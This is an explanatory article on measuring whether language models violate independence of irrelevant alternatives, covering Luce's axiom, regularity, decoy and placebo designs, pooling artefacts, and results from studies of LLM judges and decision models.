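# Measuring violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives in language models

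## Irrelevant alternatives and how a language model chooses

A chooser satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives when adding an option to a list does not change its preference between the options already there. Economists and psychologists have worked with versions of this condition since the 1950s. Researchers now test language models against it because software increasingly has these models choose from a list and acts on their choice. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, cite routing a customer's message and picking a tool for an automated agent as typical uses, and note that other programs usually assemble the list. If an extra entry that the model almost never picks can change which of the others it picks, the outcome depends on how the list happened to be put together, or on whoever planted the entry.

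A traveller is choosing between two flights. Flight A costs $400 and takes 7 hours, and flight B costs $650 and takes 4 hours. Neither flight is both cheaper and faster, so a sensible traveller could take either. The set of available options is called a menu. The menu {A, B} contains these two flights, and {A, B, C} adds a third.

### From certain choices to probable ones

For a chooser who always gives the same answer to the same question, the condition requires that if they pick A from {A, B, C}, they also pick A from {A, B}. A traveller violates it if she picks flight A when A, B and C are all on sale, but picks B once C has sold out, even though she was never going to take C. Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name applies to voting, and requires that a group's ranking of two candidates depend only on how the voters rank those two. The independence axiom of expected utility theory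 requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it when the same coin toss may replace whichever one they choose with the same third gamble.

Language models assign probabilities to answers, so the condition needs a probabilistic form. There is more than one, and the best known is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the ratio P(A)/P(B) is the same in every menu that contains both options. Suppose a chooser takes flight A with probability 0.60 and flight B with probability 0.40. If flight C is added and gets 0.10, the axiom requires that A get 0.54 and B get 0.36. Each loses a tenth of its original probability, so the ratio stays at 1.5.

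Luce also proved that, if every option has some positive probability, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive number, its strength, and is chosen with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength on the menu. Strengths of 6, 4 and 1.11 produce the figures above. An option's strength does not depend on the other options on the menu.

Regularity is the weaker requirement that adding an option never raises the probability of an option already present. Here are three ways the probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 could change when C is added and chosen a tenth of the time.

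| Effect of adding C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(A)/P(B) | Luce's axiom | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C draws on both in proportion | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 1.50 | holds | holds |
| C draws on B alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.00 | fails | holds |
| C draws on B and lifts A | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.33 | fails | fails |

When every probability is 0 or 1, regularity turns into the deterministic condition about picking A from both menus. Partly for that reason some economists regard regularity, and not Luce's axiom, as the probabilistic version of independence; Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, collect several statements to that effect. The name is therefore a poor guide to what a study tested. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, write that independence from irrelevant alternatives and regularity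 do not imply each other. Their "independence" cannot be Luce's ratio rule, which does imply regularity. (Which standard a language model ought to meet is a separate question.)

Luce's axiom implies random utility, which in turn implies regularity. A random utility chooser draws a value for every option on each occasion, from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, and takes the available option with the highest value. Luce's choosers are a special case. Adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) to the logarithm of each option's strength, then choosing the option with the highest total, gives exactly Luce's formula. Random utility implies regularity because, in any single draw, an added option C either has the highest value and is chosen, or leaves the choice between A and B unchanged. Adding C therefore never switches the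 choice from B to A, so it cannot raise A's probability of being chosen.

Neither converse holds. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, gives a counterexample to the first. Suppose people choosing a pet split evenly between "dog" and "cat", and we then add a third option, "feline". Under Luce's axiom with equal strengths, each option now gets 1/3, so adding a synonym for "cat" has reduced the share for "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3. A more believable result is 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the others. A random utility chooser can produce this result if "dog" ranks highest in half the draws and "cat" and "feline" split the other half evenly. But the ratio of "dog" to "cat" has then risen from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's axiom.

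A chooser can satisfy regularity without fitting any random utility model, but only if there are at least four options. Suppose every pair of flights splits evenly and the full menu {A, B, C, D} gives each flight 25%. In both {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, A gets 40% and each of its rivals gets 30%. The other two menus of three split equally. Regularity holds because no flight's probability rises as a menu grows. Under random utility, A would beat both B and C in 40% of draws, both B and D in 40%, and all three rivals in 25%. A would then beat B and at least one other flight in 40 + 40 − 25 = 55% of draws, which is impossible because it beats B in only 50%. An experiment that compares only {A, B} with {A, B, C} cannot detect this kind of failure, since any results from those two menus that satisfy regularity fit some random utility model.

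### What people do

Human choices violate Luce's axiom in regular patterns. In the similarity effect, an added option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. For example, a flight at $380 and 7½ hours would take more travellers from A than from B. In the attraction effect, an option gains share when a decoy is added that is worse than it in every respect but worse than its competitor in only some. A flight at $450 and 8 hours is a decoy for A because A is cheaper and faster, while B is faster but more expensive. In the compromise effect, an option gains share because the added option makes it the middle of the range, as a flight at $900 and 3 hours would do for B.

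Unlike the similarity effect, the attraction effect can violate regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) established this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, with an experiment that is the origin of the decoy designs now used with language models. They gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. The students almost never chose the decoys (about 2% of choices), yet the share of the target, the option that dominates the decoy, rose in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups, by 9.2 percentage points on average.

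The differences behind that average range from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so sampling error alone could shift any one comparison by about nine points. The evidence is that 18 of the 24 comparisons went the same way. When Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was much smaller, with 56% choosing the target with a decoy and 53% without. They attributed this to students repeating their earlier answers. Before this experiment, regularity had seemed to be the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted.

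Language models show at least the similarity effect. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes a test in which four language models judged answers written by other models, sometimes with an added "sibling" answer from a model related to one already represented. When all prompts were pooled, the sibling took votes disproportionately from the related model's answer. But some of that effect may come from the pooling. Suppose half the prompts give A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other half give 0.4 and 0.6, for averages of 0.60 and 0.40. A new option C then takes half the choices in the first group and almost none in the second. Luce's axiom holds within each group, yet the averages become 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C, and the ratio of A to B drops from 1.5 to 1.14. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that the effect shrank when the comparison was made within prompts,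 though two of the four judges still showed a smaller one.

### Scores, softmax and log-odds

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the probability of token i after prompt x is

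P(i | x) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ),

where u_i(x) is the logit and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can often set.

To get a choice from a language model, an experimenter can list two flights under the letters A and B, ask for one letter, and read the probabilities of the two letter tokens. Here, "choice" and "preference" refer only to these probabilities. Suppose the logits are 20.405 for "A" and 20.000 for "B", and the temperature is 1. The odds of A against B are e to the power 0.405, or 1.5. Other tokens don't affect these odds, because they contribute only to the denominator that both probabilities share. If the experimenter ignores the other tokens and rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.40. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the scaled logits and raises A's probability to 0.69, while doubling the temperature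 from 1 lowers it to 0.55. The temperature setting can therefore magnify or shrink the differences the experimenter is trying to measure.

The log-odds, ln[P(A)/P(B)], is the natural logarithm of the odds and is measured in nats. It equals the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature. Even odds are 0 nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by 2.718. The log-odds shift is the log-odds in the larger menu minus the log-odds in the smaller one. Luce's axiom is equivalent to a shift of zero. For the three outcomes in the table above, the shifts are 0, 0.29 and 0.44 nats. Unlike a difference in percentage points, a given shift always multiplies the odds by the same factor. A shift of 0.29 nats multiplies them by 4/3, whether that takes A from 60% to 67% of the choices between A and B, or from 95% to 96%.

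### One prompt and two prompts

Softmax has the same form as Luce's formula, with the exponential of the scaled logit in place of strength. Within one prompt, the odds between any two options therefore depend only on their own logits. If a prompt lists three flights and an engineer removes the token "C" from the softmax sum, the probabilities of "A" and "B" rise by the same proportion and their ratio does not change. Buchanan and Foster prove the matching result for random utility, that adding Gumbel noise scaled by the temperature to the logits and taking the largest gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

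Using a softmax does not make a language model satisfy Luce's axiom by construction. Any list of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms, so fitting the formula on one prompt places no restriction on the probabilities of the answers. Luce's axiom restricts how choice probabilities on one menu relate to those on another, and offering a language model another menu means sending it another prompt.

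The longer menu is a new input, and the model computes every score afresh. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a vector of numbers. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention blends into that vector information from the tokens before it. The logits for the answer come from the vector at the final position, after the whole list. The words "Flight C: $450, 8 hours" thus feed into the score of the letter "A" as well as that of "C". Write x for the prompt with two flights and x′ for the prompt with three. The log-odds shift is then

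([u_A(x′) − u_B(x′)] − [u_A(x) − u_B(x)]) / τ,

and softmax does nothing to make the two brackets equal. Let the gap be 0.405 in the short prompt and 0.847 in the long one, with C at 10%. The result is the bottom row of the table: softmax holds exactly in each prompt, and across the two prompts both Luce's axiom and regularity fail.

Buchanan and Foster therefore treat this as an empirical question. When they added a clearly worse third asset to a menu of two investments, it could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, even though the model's ranking of assets stayed fairly stable.

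A model can satisfy Luce's axiom by design, but it then never processes the options together. Teng and colleagues prove that if a choice rule gives every option a positive probability, ignores the order of the options and obeys Luce's axiom, it must be a softmax over scores that each depend only on the situation, the question and one option. They built such a system by having the model read each option in its own block, with the other options hidden. They compared it with the usual letter prompt on two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, after training both methods on the same data. Adding one irrelevant option moved about 3% of the letter prompt's answers from one original option to another, but none of the blocked version's, as the design guarantees. Some of the 3% may have come from later options shifting to new positions and letters, rather than from the content of the added option.

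Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made a similar comparison on the task of sorting bank customers' messages and other short requests by intent. In Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, adding one option typically shifted the log-odds by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which reads the full list in its prompt, the shift was 0.70 to 1.10 nats, enough to double or triple the odds. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the whole list, but it does show how far the odds can move while softmax works correctly in every prompt.

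## Deciding what counts as a violation

Adding an option can double a model's odds of choosing A over B and leave A the favourite, while a much smaller shift can make B the favourite if the two were nearly tied. An experimenter therefore has to decide which results count as a violation before running a test.

### Three standards

Luce's axiom is the strictest standard, since any change in the ratio P(A)/P(B) when C is added violates it. Regularity is violated only if adding C makes A or B more probable. A third standard counts only reversals, where A is more likely than B in one menu and less likely in the other. C becoming the most likely answer is not a violation, because C was not available before. The table applies all three standards to invented results.

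| P(A), P(B) without C | P(A), P(B), P(C) with C | Log-odds shift | Luce's axiom | Regularity | Favourite of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 | +0.19 | fails | holds | stays A |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.66, 0.28, 0.06 | +0.45 | fails | fails | stays A |
| 0.52, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | −0.20 | fails | holds | changes to B |

Every row breaks Luce's axiom, because neither of the other two failures can occur if the ratio of A's probability to B's is unchanged. Those two failures can occur separately. The change to 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06 violates regularity by raising A's probability, but A remains the favourite. The change to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 makes B the favourite without violating regularity, since A's and B's probabilities both fall.

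Whether the favourite changes depends heavily on how close the initial choice was. A shift of just over 0.08 nats towards B overturns a lead of 0.52 to 0.48, while overturning 0.60 to 0.40 takes 0.41 nats and overturning 0.95 to 0.05 takes 2.94. The number of changed favourites therefore depends partly on how many close choices the test set contains.

Whether a shift in the odds between A and B violates regularity depends on how many of the choices C gets. Suppose A and B start with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If C gets 10% of the choices, A's probability rises only if the log-odds shift towards A by more than about 0.29 nats. If C gets 2%, a shift of just over 0.05 nats is enough. If C gets none, A and B still share all the choices, so any change in their ratio raises the probability of one of them, and regularity becomes as strict as Luce's axiom.

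Different standards can give very different results, as they did for Jev, the hosted decision model that Rajput and colleagues mainly studied. They took contested customer messages, for which Jev gave both the correct label and its strongest rival at least 5%, and added an unrelated news topic to the two labels. The topic received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet it typically shifted the log odds between the labels by 0.20 to 0.23 nats beyond run-to-run noise. Because the topic received so little, a shift of that size means that one of the original labels gained probability, by about five percentage points if the two started out even. But when they added a single option to the banking questions, the top answer changed in only 14 to 16% of contested messages and 5 to 6% of all messages. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label raised these figures to 31% and 15%, though some of those changes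 may be switches to the paraphrase.

The right standard depends on how the answer is used. If a program acts only on the top answer, a violation matters only when it changes that answer. Rajput and colleagues point out that callers also compare the probabilities with thresholds, log them and compare them across calls, and for those uses a changed ratio matters even when the top answer is the same. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes putting questions from the World Values Survey to language models, and illustrates what happened when an answer was removed. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to family being "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the missing answer had attracted very little probability. Adding the option would therefore raise "very important" by nine points and its odds against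 "not very important" from 5 to 12, a shift of 0.88 nats, without changing the top answer.

### Averages over prompts

Experimenters usually average over wordings, topics or option orders, and this pooling alone can break Luce's axiom, as it did with the two groups of prompts described earlier. The effect can be large. Suppose an experiment uses two wordings equally often, and the strengths of A, B and C are 8, 1 and 1 under the first wording and 1, 1 and 8 under the second.

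| | P(A), P(B) in {A, B} | P(A), P(B), P(C) in {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.889, 0.111 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Wording 2 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Average | 0.694, 0.306 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |
| Odds of A against B in the average | 2.27 | 4.50 |

Adding C leaves the odds of A over B unchanged within each wording, at 8 to 1 under wording 1 and 1 to 1 under wording 2, but the log odds computed from the averaged probabilities shift by 0.68 nats. This happens because C takes most of the choices under wording 2, so the remaining choices of A or B come mostly from wording 1, where A is far ahead.

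The size of this artefact has a simple formula. For each prompt, let p be A's share of the choices in {A, B} and c the probability of C in the larger menu. Write p̄ and c̄ for their averages over prompts. If Luce's axiom holds on every prompt, then A's share of the pooled choices between A and B in the larger menu is

p̄ − cov(c, p)/(1 − c̄),

where the covariance cov(c, p) is positive when C tends to do well on the same prompts as A. The pooled odds stay fixed only if the covariance is zero. Otherwise, adding C appears to hurt whichever option does well on the same prompts as C. In the example the covariance is −0.068 and c̄ is 0.45, which takes A's share from 0.694 to 0.818.

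Pooling prompts can also make the favourite appear to change when the odds between A and B haven't changed on any prompt. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, and otherwise chooses B. On average, A leads by 0.55 to 0.45. If C is then added and takes half the choices in the first group and almost none in the second, B leads by about 0.43 to 0.33, even though the odds between A and B are the same as before within each group.

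It cannot produce a false regularity failure, provided both menus use the same mix of prompts. Let w_i be the fraction of the experiment that uses prompt i, and P_i the probabilities on that prompt. If regularity holds on every prompt, then

Σ w_i P_i(A in {A, B, C}) ≤ Σ w_i P_i(A in {A, B}),

because each term on the left is no larger than the matching term on the right. The two sums are A's pooled probabilities. If the pooled probability of A rises, it must therefore have risen on at least one prompt. The reverse does not hold. If A goes from 0.50 to 0.60 under one wording and from 0.50 to 0.30 under another, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and hides the failure.

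The proof holds only if the weights w_i are the same on both sides. Suppose A has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 under two wordings, and adding C lowers each by 0.05. If each wording supplies half of the usable answers for the smaller menu, A averages 0.60. If the first wording supplies 80% of them for the larger menu, A averages 0.67 and appears to have gained. The mix could change like this if the experimenter discards refusals and adding C makes the model refuse more often under the second wording than under the first.

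Economists who study populations rely on a similar condition. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, call it stability, meaning that the mix of preferences among the choosers does not depend on the menu. They prove that stability alone is consistent with any pattern of choices if choosers may overlook some options, and different ones in different menus. A regularity failure thus shows that choices depend on the menu, but not that preferences do. Choosers who always rank A above B might notice A more often when C appears next to it.

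### A menu test with language models as judges

The judging test in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* shows how much pooling can matter. Eight inexpensive models first answered 200 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers. They included two pairs of successive versions, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two pairs of different sizes, such as Qwen3 14B and 32B. The four judges saw a prompt with two or three anonymous answers and replied with the letter of the best one.

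The main comparison uses two menus of three answers. The first menu contains answers from two siblings and an unrelated outsider. The second replaces the second sibling's answer with a placebo, which is an answer from another unrelated model. Luce's axiom implies that the odds of the outsider against the first sibling are the same in both menus. If the second sibling takes its votes mainly from the first, those odds are higher in the menu with both siblings. Using three answers in both menus removes any effect of length, but the comparison then cannot test regularity, because regularity concerns a menu and a larger one that contains it.

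Four sibling pairs, each with four outsiders, gave 16 such comparisons. Every judge saw each menu three times per prompt, with the answers rotated through the three positions. Rotation does not fully remove the effect of position. If a judge sometimes picks a letter regardless of content, every answer gets the same small bonus, which pulls the odds between the outsider and the first sibling towards even. The pull is stronger when a strong third answer leaves those two with few votes. To account for this, one version of the placebo came from a model about as strong as the sibling it replaced. The table gives the shifts relative to this matched placebo, in nats, with 95% intervals.

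| Judge | Pooled over prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Mean of the four | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

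A randomly drawn placebo gave the same pooled mean, so a difference in strength does not explain the shift. The effect is small, since a shift of 0.10 nats would move a 50% choice probability to 52.5%.

Pooling probably accounts for part of the shift. Siblings tend to do well on the same prompts. In the two-answer comparisons, the correlation between two models' shares of wins across prompts was 0.35 for versions of one model, 0.27 for different sizes, and 0.09 for unrelated models. By the formula above, that correlation alone can make one sibling appear to hurt the other. But nearly all of the shift remains within prompts for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, so pooling explains little of it for those judges, while no clear shift remains for the other two. The within-prompt estimates are imprecise because there are only three judgments of each menu per prompt, and the interval for their mean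 allows a shift nearly as large as the pooled one.

### When the menu should matter

Some breaches of Luce's axiom are sensible, as with "dog", "cat" and "feline". The economist Gérard Debreu raised the same objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over one of a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5, and likes a second recording of the symphony just as much as the first. When all three are on offer, Luce's axiom lowers the probability of choosing Debussy to 3/7, so a listener who prefers Debussy to either Beethoven recording would choose Beethoven more often than Debussy. Later authors retold the example with a commuter who can take a car or a red bus, and is then also offered a blue bus.

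If Debussy instead stays at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings split the rest equally, the odds of Debussy against the first Beethoven recording double, and a test of Luce's axiom would show a large violation of 0.69 nats. The violation disappears when the two Beethoven recordings are counted as one option, which is why tests that add a clone also look at the combined probability of the clone and its original. The judges' pooled shift of 0.10 nats is about a seventh of what a perfect duplicate would produce this way. However, similarity does not justify a violation of regularity, because a second Beethoven recording is no reason to choose Debussy more often.

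Far more apparent violations can be excused when the menu itself gives the chooser information. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who can have salmon or steak and orders salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen to cook steak well. When the waiter returns to say that snails and frogs' legs are also available, the diner switches to steak. He dislikes both new dishes but takes them as a sign of a good kitchen. Amartya Sen gave a similar case in a 1993 paper on the consistency of choice. Someone invited to tea by a distant acquaintance may accept if the alternative is going home, but go home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the guest learns something about the host from the offer.

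If the diner's choices were probabilities, they would fail all three standards, since steak becomes both more probable and the favourite. But he acted reasonably on what he learned. Sen concluded that choices cannot be called consistent or inconsistent without some view of what the chooser is trying to achieve. So a result counts as a violation only if the added option gives no relevant information about A or B. One precaution is to name C in both prompts and describe it as unavailable in one, so that both prompts include the information that C exists.

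An explanation based on information still has to fit the result. In the survey example, removing "not at all important" arguably broadens the meaning of "not very important" by making it the strongest denial on the list. That would explain why people who would have chosen the missing answer choose "not very important" instead, but there were hardly any such responses, and it doesn't obviously explain why "very important" should lose nine points.

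### Questions with a correct answer

Many menus given to language models list possible answers to a factual question. Suppose a support system must decide which team should handle a request, and the probabilities given the request are 0.42 for billing, 0.28 for engineering, 0.10 for retention and 0.20 for some other team. A model that must choose from a list can only give each team's probability assuming the right team is listed. With billing and engineering on the list, it should answer 0.60 and 0.40. With retention added, it should answer 0.525, 0.35 and 0.125. The odds of billing against engineering are 1.5 in both cases, as Luce's axiom requires. For such questions, the axiom follows from the rules of probability without any assumption about preferences.

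Feng (2026) used this reasoning in *JevBench* to build tests for 21 openly released decision models, which return a probability for each listed answer. Feng did not test general chat models. The derivation works only if the options exclude one another, so Feng exempts near-duplicates from Luce's axiom and instead requires that the probabilities of an option and its duplicate add up to the option's original probability. On average, the models passed 67% of the tests of that rule. Feng also exempts decoys that are weaker versions of a listed answer, because any case that fits the decoy also fits the stronger answer. That exemption does not apply to decoys among products, because a flight at $450 and 8 hours is a different flight from A, however similar the two are.

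Three kinds of test remain for Luce's axiom. The models passed 87% of the tests that added an off-topic option, 72% of those that removed an option, and 67% of those that offered only two of the original options. Three models passed every test, and their accuracies on the benchmark's questions were 88%, 72% and 64%. A dummy model that gave all options equal probability on every question also passed every test, so stable odds are not evidence of good answers.

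A model passed a test if its probabilities for the options common to both menus, rescaled to sum to one, changed by no more than 0.05, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. Some tolerance is necessary because measured ratios are almost never exactly equal, but this threshold is lenient in some cases. For example, suppose a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and adding C changes these to 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C. The model would pass even though its favourite changes from A to B, because A's share of the choices between A and B falls only from 0.520 to 0.471. A model would also pass if A's share rose from 0.95 to 0.99, a shift of 1.65 nats in log-odds.

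The assumption that the right answer is on the list matters most in a further test, which replaces one option with "none of the other options". If the right answer must be listed, the new option means the same as the one it replaced and should get the same probability. Otherwise, the new option also covers every unlisted answer. In the support example, if "none of the other options" replaces retention, the new option gets 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, whereas retention had 0.125. The test would count this as a failure, although the probabilities are coherent.

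The models failed 272 of the 504 tests of this kind. Feng checked how many of the failures this second reading could explain. The second reading allows the new option to get more than the one it replaced, but not less. In 111 of the failures (41%), the new option got less by over 0.05, so those cases are incoherent on either reading. The other 161 may still be incoherent on the second reading, because it also requires the odds between the remaining options to stay fixed, as they do in the example (0.42 to 0.28). The count does not cover this requirement.

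### Lists that other people assemble

The diner can draw a sound inference from the menu because the kitchen decides what it serves. When software chooses from a list, the list may not carry that kind of information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a system that routes requests to tools. When engineers add or retire a tool, the system's choice among the unchanged tools can shift, even for requests unrelated to the new one. The longer list reflects the engineers' work and gives no information about the request. Someone can also plant an entry to exploit whatever the model infers from it. The operator may therefore want the system's choice among tools not to depend on what else is listed, even where a person would be right to take the other options into account.

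Luce's axiom does not fully provide this. Suppose a model gives flights A and B equal strength, and a seller lists B under five names. Under the axiom, A's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/6. An operator worried about planted entries would prefer a model that broke the axiom here and split B's half among the copies. Adding an option can also push a probability below a threshold. In the support example, billing falls from 0.60 to 0.525 when retention joins the list, so a program that acts only above 0.55 stops acting, although the odds between the original options have not changed.

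Rajput and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The ratio between two options' probabilities of "yes" typically changed by no more than 0.02 nats, even with well over a hundred options. But the option with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the option Jev chose from the full list.

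## Choosing the options and the option to add

An experimenter can choose which option to add, whereas the operator of a routing system has to accept the options on its list. The experimenter's choice determines what a change in the odds can mean.

### Five menus

A full set of menus contains the original pair, flight A ($400, 7 hours) and flight B ($650, 4 hours), plus four menus that each add one flight to it.

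| Added flight | Compared with A and B | What could move the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Nothing (this is the baseline) |
| Decoy for B: $700, 4.5 hours | Worse than B in both respects; faster than A but more expensive | A longer list, and the flattering comparison with B |
| Decoy for A: $450, 7.5 hours | Worse than A in both respects; cheaper than B but slower | A longer list, and the flattering comparison with A |
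| Placebo: $700, 8 hours | Worse than both flights in both respects | A longer list |
| Clone of B: "a four-hour journey, fare $650" | The same flight as B | A longer list, and B's choices splitting between two descriptions |

Subtracting the placebo's log-odds shift from a decoy's isolates the effect of the added flight being worse than only one of the others, because both menus list three flights and the added one is always a bad buy. Subtracting one decoy's shift from the other's also removes the effect of menu length, and it doubles the signal if the two decoys work equally well. The clone tests whether the model treats two descriptions of the same flight as one option, provided the experimenter sums the probabilities of B and its copy.

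A simple scoring rule shows why a decoy and a placebo can have different effects. Suppose a chooser gives each flight a point for every rival it beats on price and another for every rival it beats on time. In the pair, A and B have one point each. The decoy for B is worse than B on both price and time but worse than A only on price, so adding it gives B three points and A two. The placebo is worse than both flights on both attributes, so adding it instead gives each of them three points. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a more general chooser of this type, who gives more attention to some attributes than to others, can change which option they prefer when a decoy is added.

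Without a placebo, an experimenter can't tell a decoy's effect from the effect of a longer list. Suppose any third flight moves the odds 0.20 nats towards B, and each decoy also moves them 0.10 nats towards its target.

| Menu | Log-odds shift | A's share of the choices between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | | 0.600 |
| With the decoy for B | −0.30 | 0.526 |
| With the placebo | −0.20 | 0.551 |
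| With the decoy for A | −0.10 | 0.576 |

Comparing the model's choices from the pair alone with its choices after adding B's decoy would give an attraction effect three times its true size. Someone who made this comparison only with A's decoy would conclude that the decoy made the model less likely to choose A.

The results were similar for Jev, the hosted decision model that Rajput and colleagues tested on customers' messages. Adding a label similar to the strongest wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.099 nats on average. But an unrelated news topic moved them the same way by 0.046 nats, and a randomly chosen label by 0.034, so a third to a half of the first shift would have appeared without the similarity. A label similar to the correct answer seemed to have no effect, with a shift of 0.008 nats, though compared with the news topic it may have moved the odds slightly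 away from the correct answer. Single messages showed shifts of about 0.2 nats in either direction, so one or two decoy questions would reveal very little.

A placebo can have a very large effect. Buchanan and Foster's placebo was an extra asset in their investment menus, worse than both original assets on return and risk. They score stability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds between the original assets did not change. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, 0.92, which a single shift of 0.16 nats in the log odds would produce. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, 0.12, which would take a shift of 2.7 nats. Experimenters therefore have to measure the size of the effect on the model and task they are studying.

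No placebo is perfectly neutral either. The one at $700 and 8 hours widens the menu's price range from $250 to $300 and its duration range from 3 hours to 4. If a model judges differences relative to the range, A's price advantage shrinks to 83% of the range and B's time advantage to 75%, which slightly favours A. A placebo at $700 and 7.6 hours would shrink both to 83%. Testing several placebos shows how much these differences affect the model's choices.

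### Does the model see that the decoy is worse?

A decoy can make B look better only if the model ranks B above the decoy. To check this, the experimenter offers only B and its decoy, in both orders, and the model should choose B almost every time. The decoy for A needs the same check against A, and the placebo needs one against each flight. When the clone is paired with B, the model should choose each about equally often. If it doesn't, it prefers one of the two wordings, and results from the menu with the clone will mix that preference with the effect of duplication.

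Buchanan and Foster ran this kind of check on twelve models, using pairs in which one asset had both a higher return and a lower risk, and all twelve got a perfect score. However, the score only requires the better asset to be the more probable choice, so a split of 51% to 49% would pass. A decoy needs a stricter standard. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over its decoy only 70% of the time. Under Luce's axiom, the decoy would then get about 15% of the choices in the larger menu. That is enough to compete with B and far more than the 2% that decoys received from students in the original 1982 experiment, so the decoy's share in the larger menu is also worth reporting.

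A model may recognize that another option dominates a particular decoy and still not react to that decoy. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found that the effect depended on where the decoy's qualifications lay relative to the other candidates'. A single decoy that has no effect is therefore weak evidence of stability, and it makes sense to try several, ranging from $660 and 4.1 hours to $800 and 5.5 hours.

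Labels have no prices or durations, so no label dominates another. Rajput and colleagues instead used a program that turns each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and added the label closest to A or to B. This label is similar to its neighbour without being a worse version of it, so it tests the similarity effect more directly than the attraction effect. The main risk is that the added label could be a correct answer. A language model that reviewed 300 of these labels flagged four as plausibly correct, and Rajput and colleagues estimate that about 15 more such labels remained among the messages they analysed.

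### Finding close choices

A shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.57, but it moves 0.99 only to 0.987 (or to 0.993, if it favours the leading option). For a small shift s, the probability changes by about

s × p(1 − p),

where p is the starting probability. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at 0.99. An experimenter who samples answers needs about 25 times as many to detect the same shift at 0.99 as at 0.50. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in a sampled choice carries this same weight. They recommend a broad first round of questions, followed by a second round concentrated where the first found the model nearly indifferent.

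Rounding causes a related problem. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places. One step from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02 changes the log-odds by 0.70 nats, whereas one step from even odds changes them by 0.04.

Lopsided choices are common when one attribute dominates. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models shopped from lists of three products, and having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 74 to 98 percentage points. The paper notes that such large effects leave less room for other attributes. A nudge towards one product was worth 25 points with Claude Sonnet 4, where the rating mattered least, and 5 points with o3, where it mattered most. (Llama 4 Maverick breaks the pattern, with a rating effect of 76 points and a nudge effect of only 6.)

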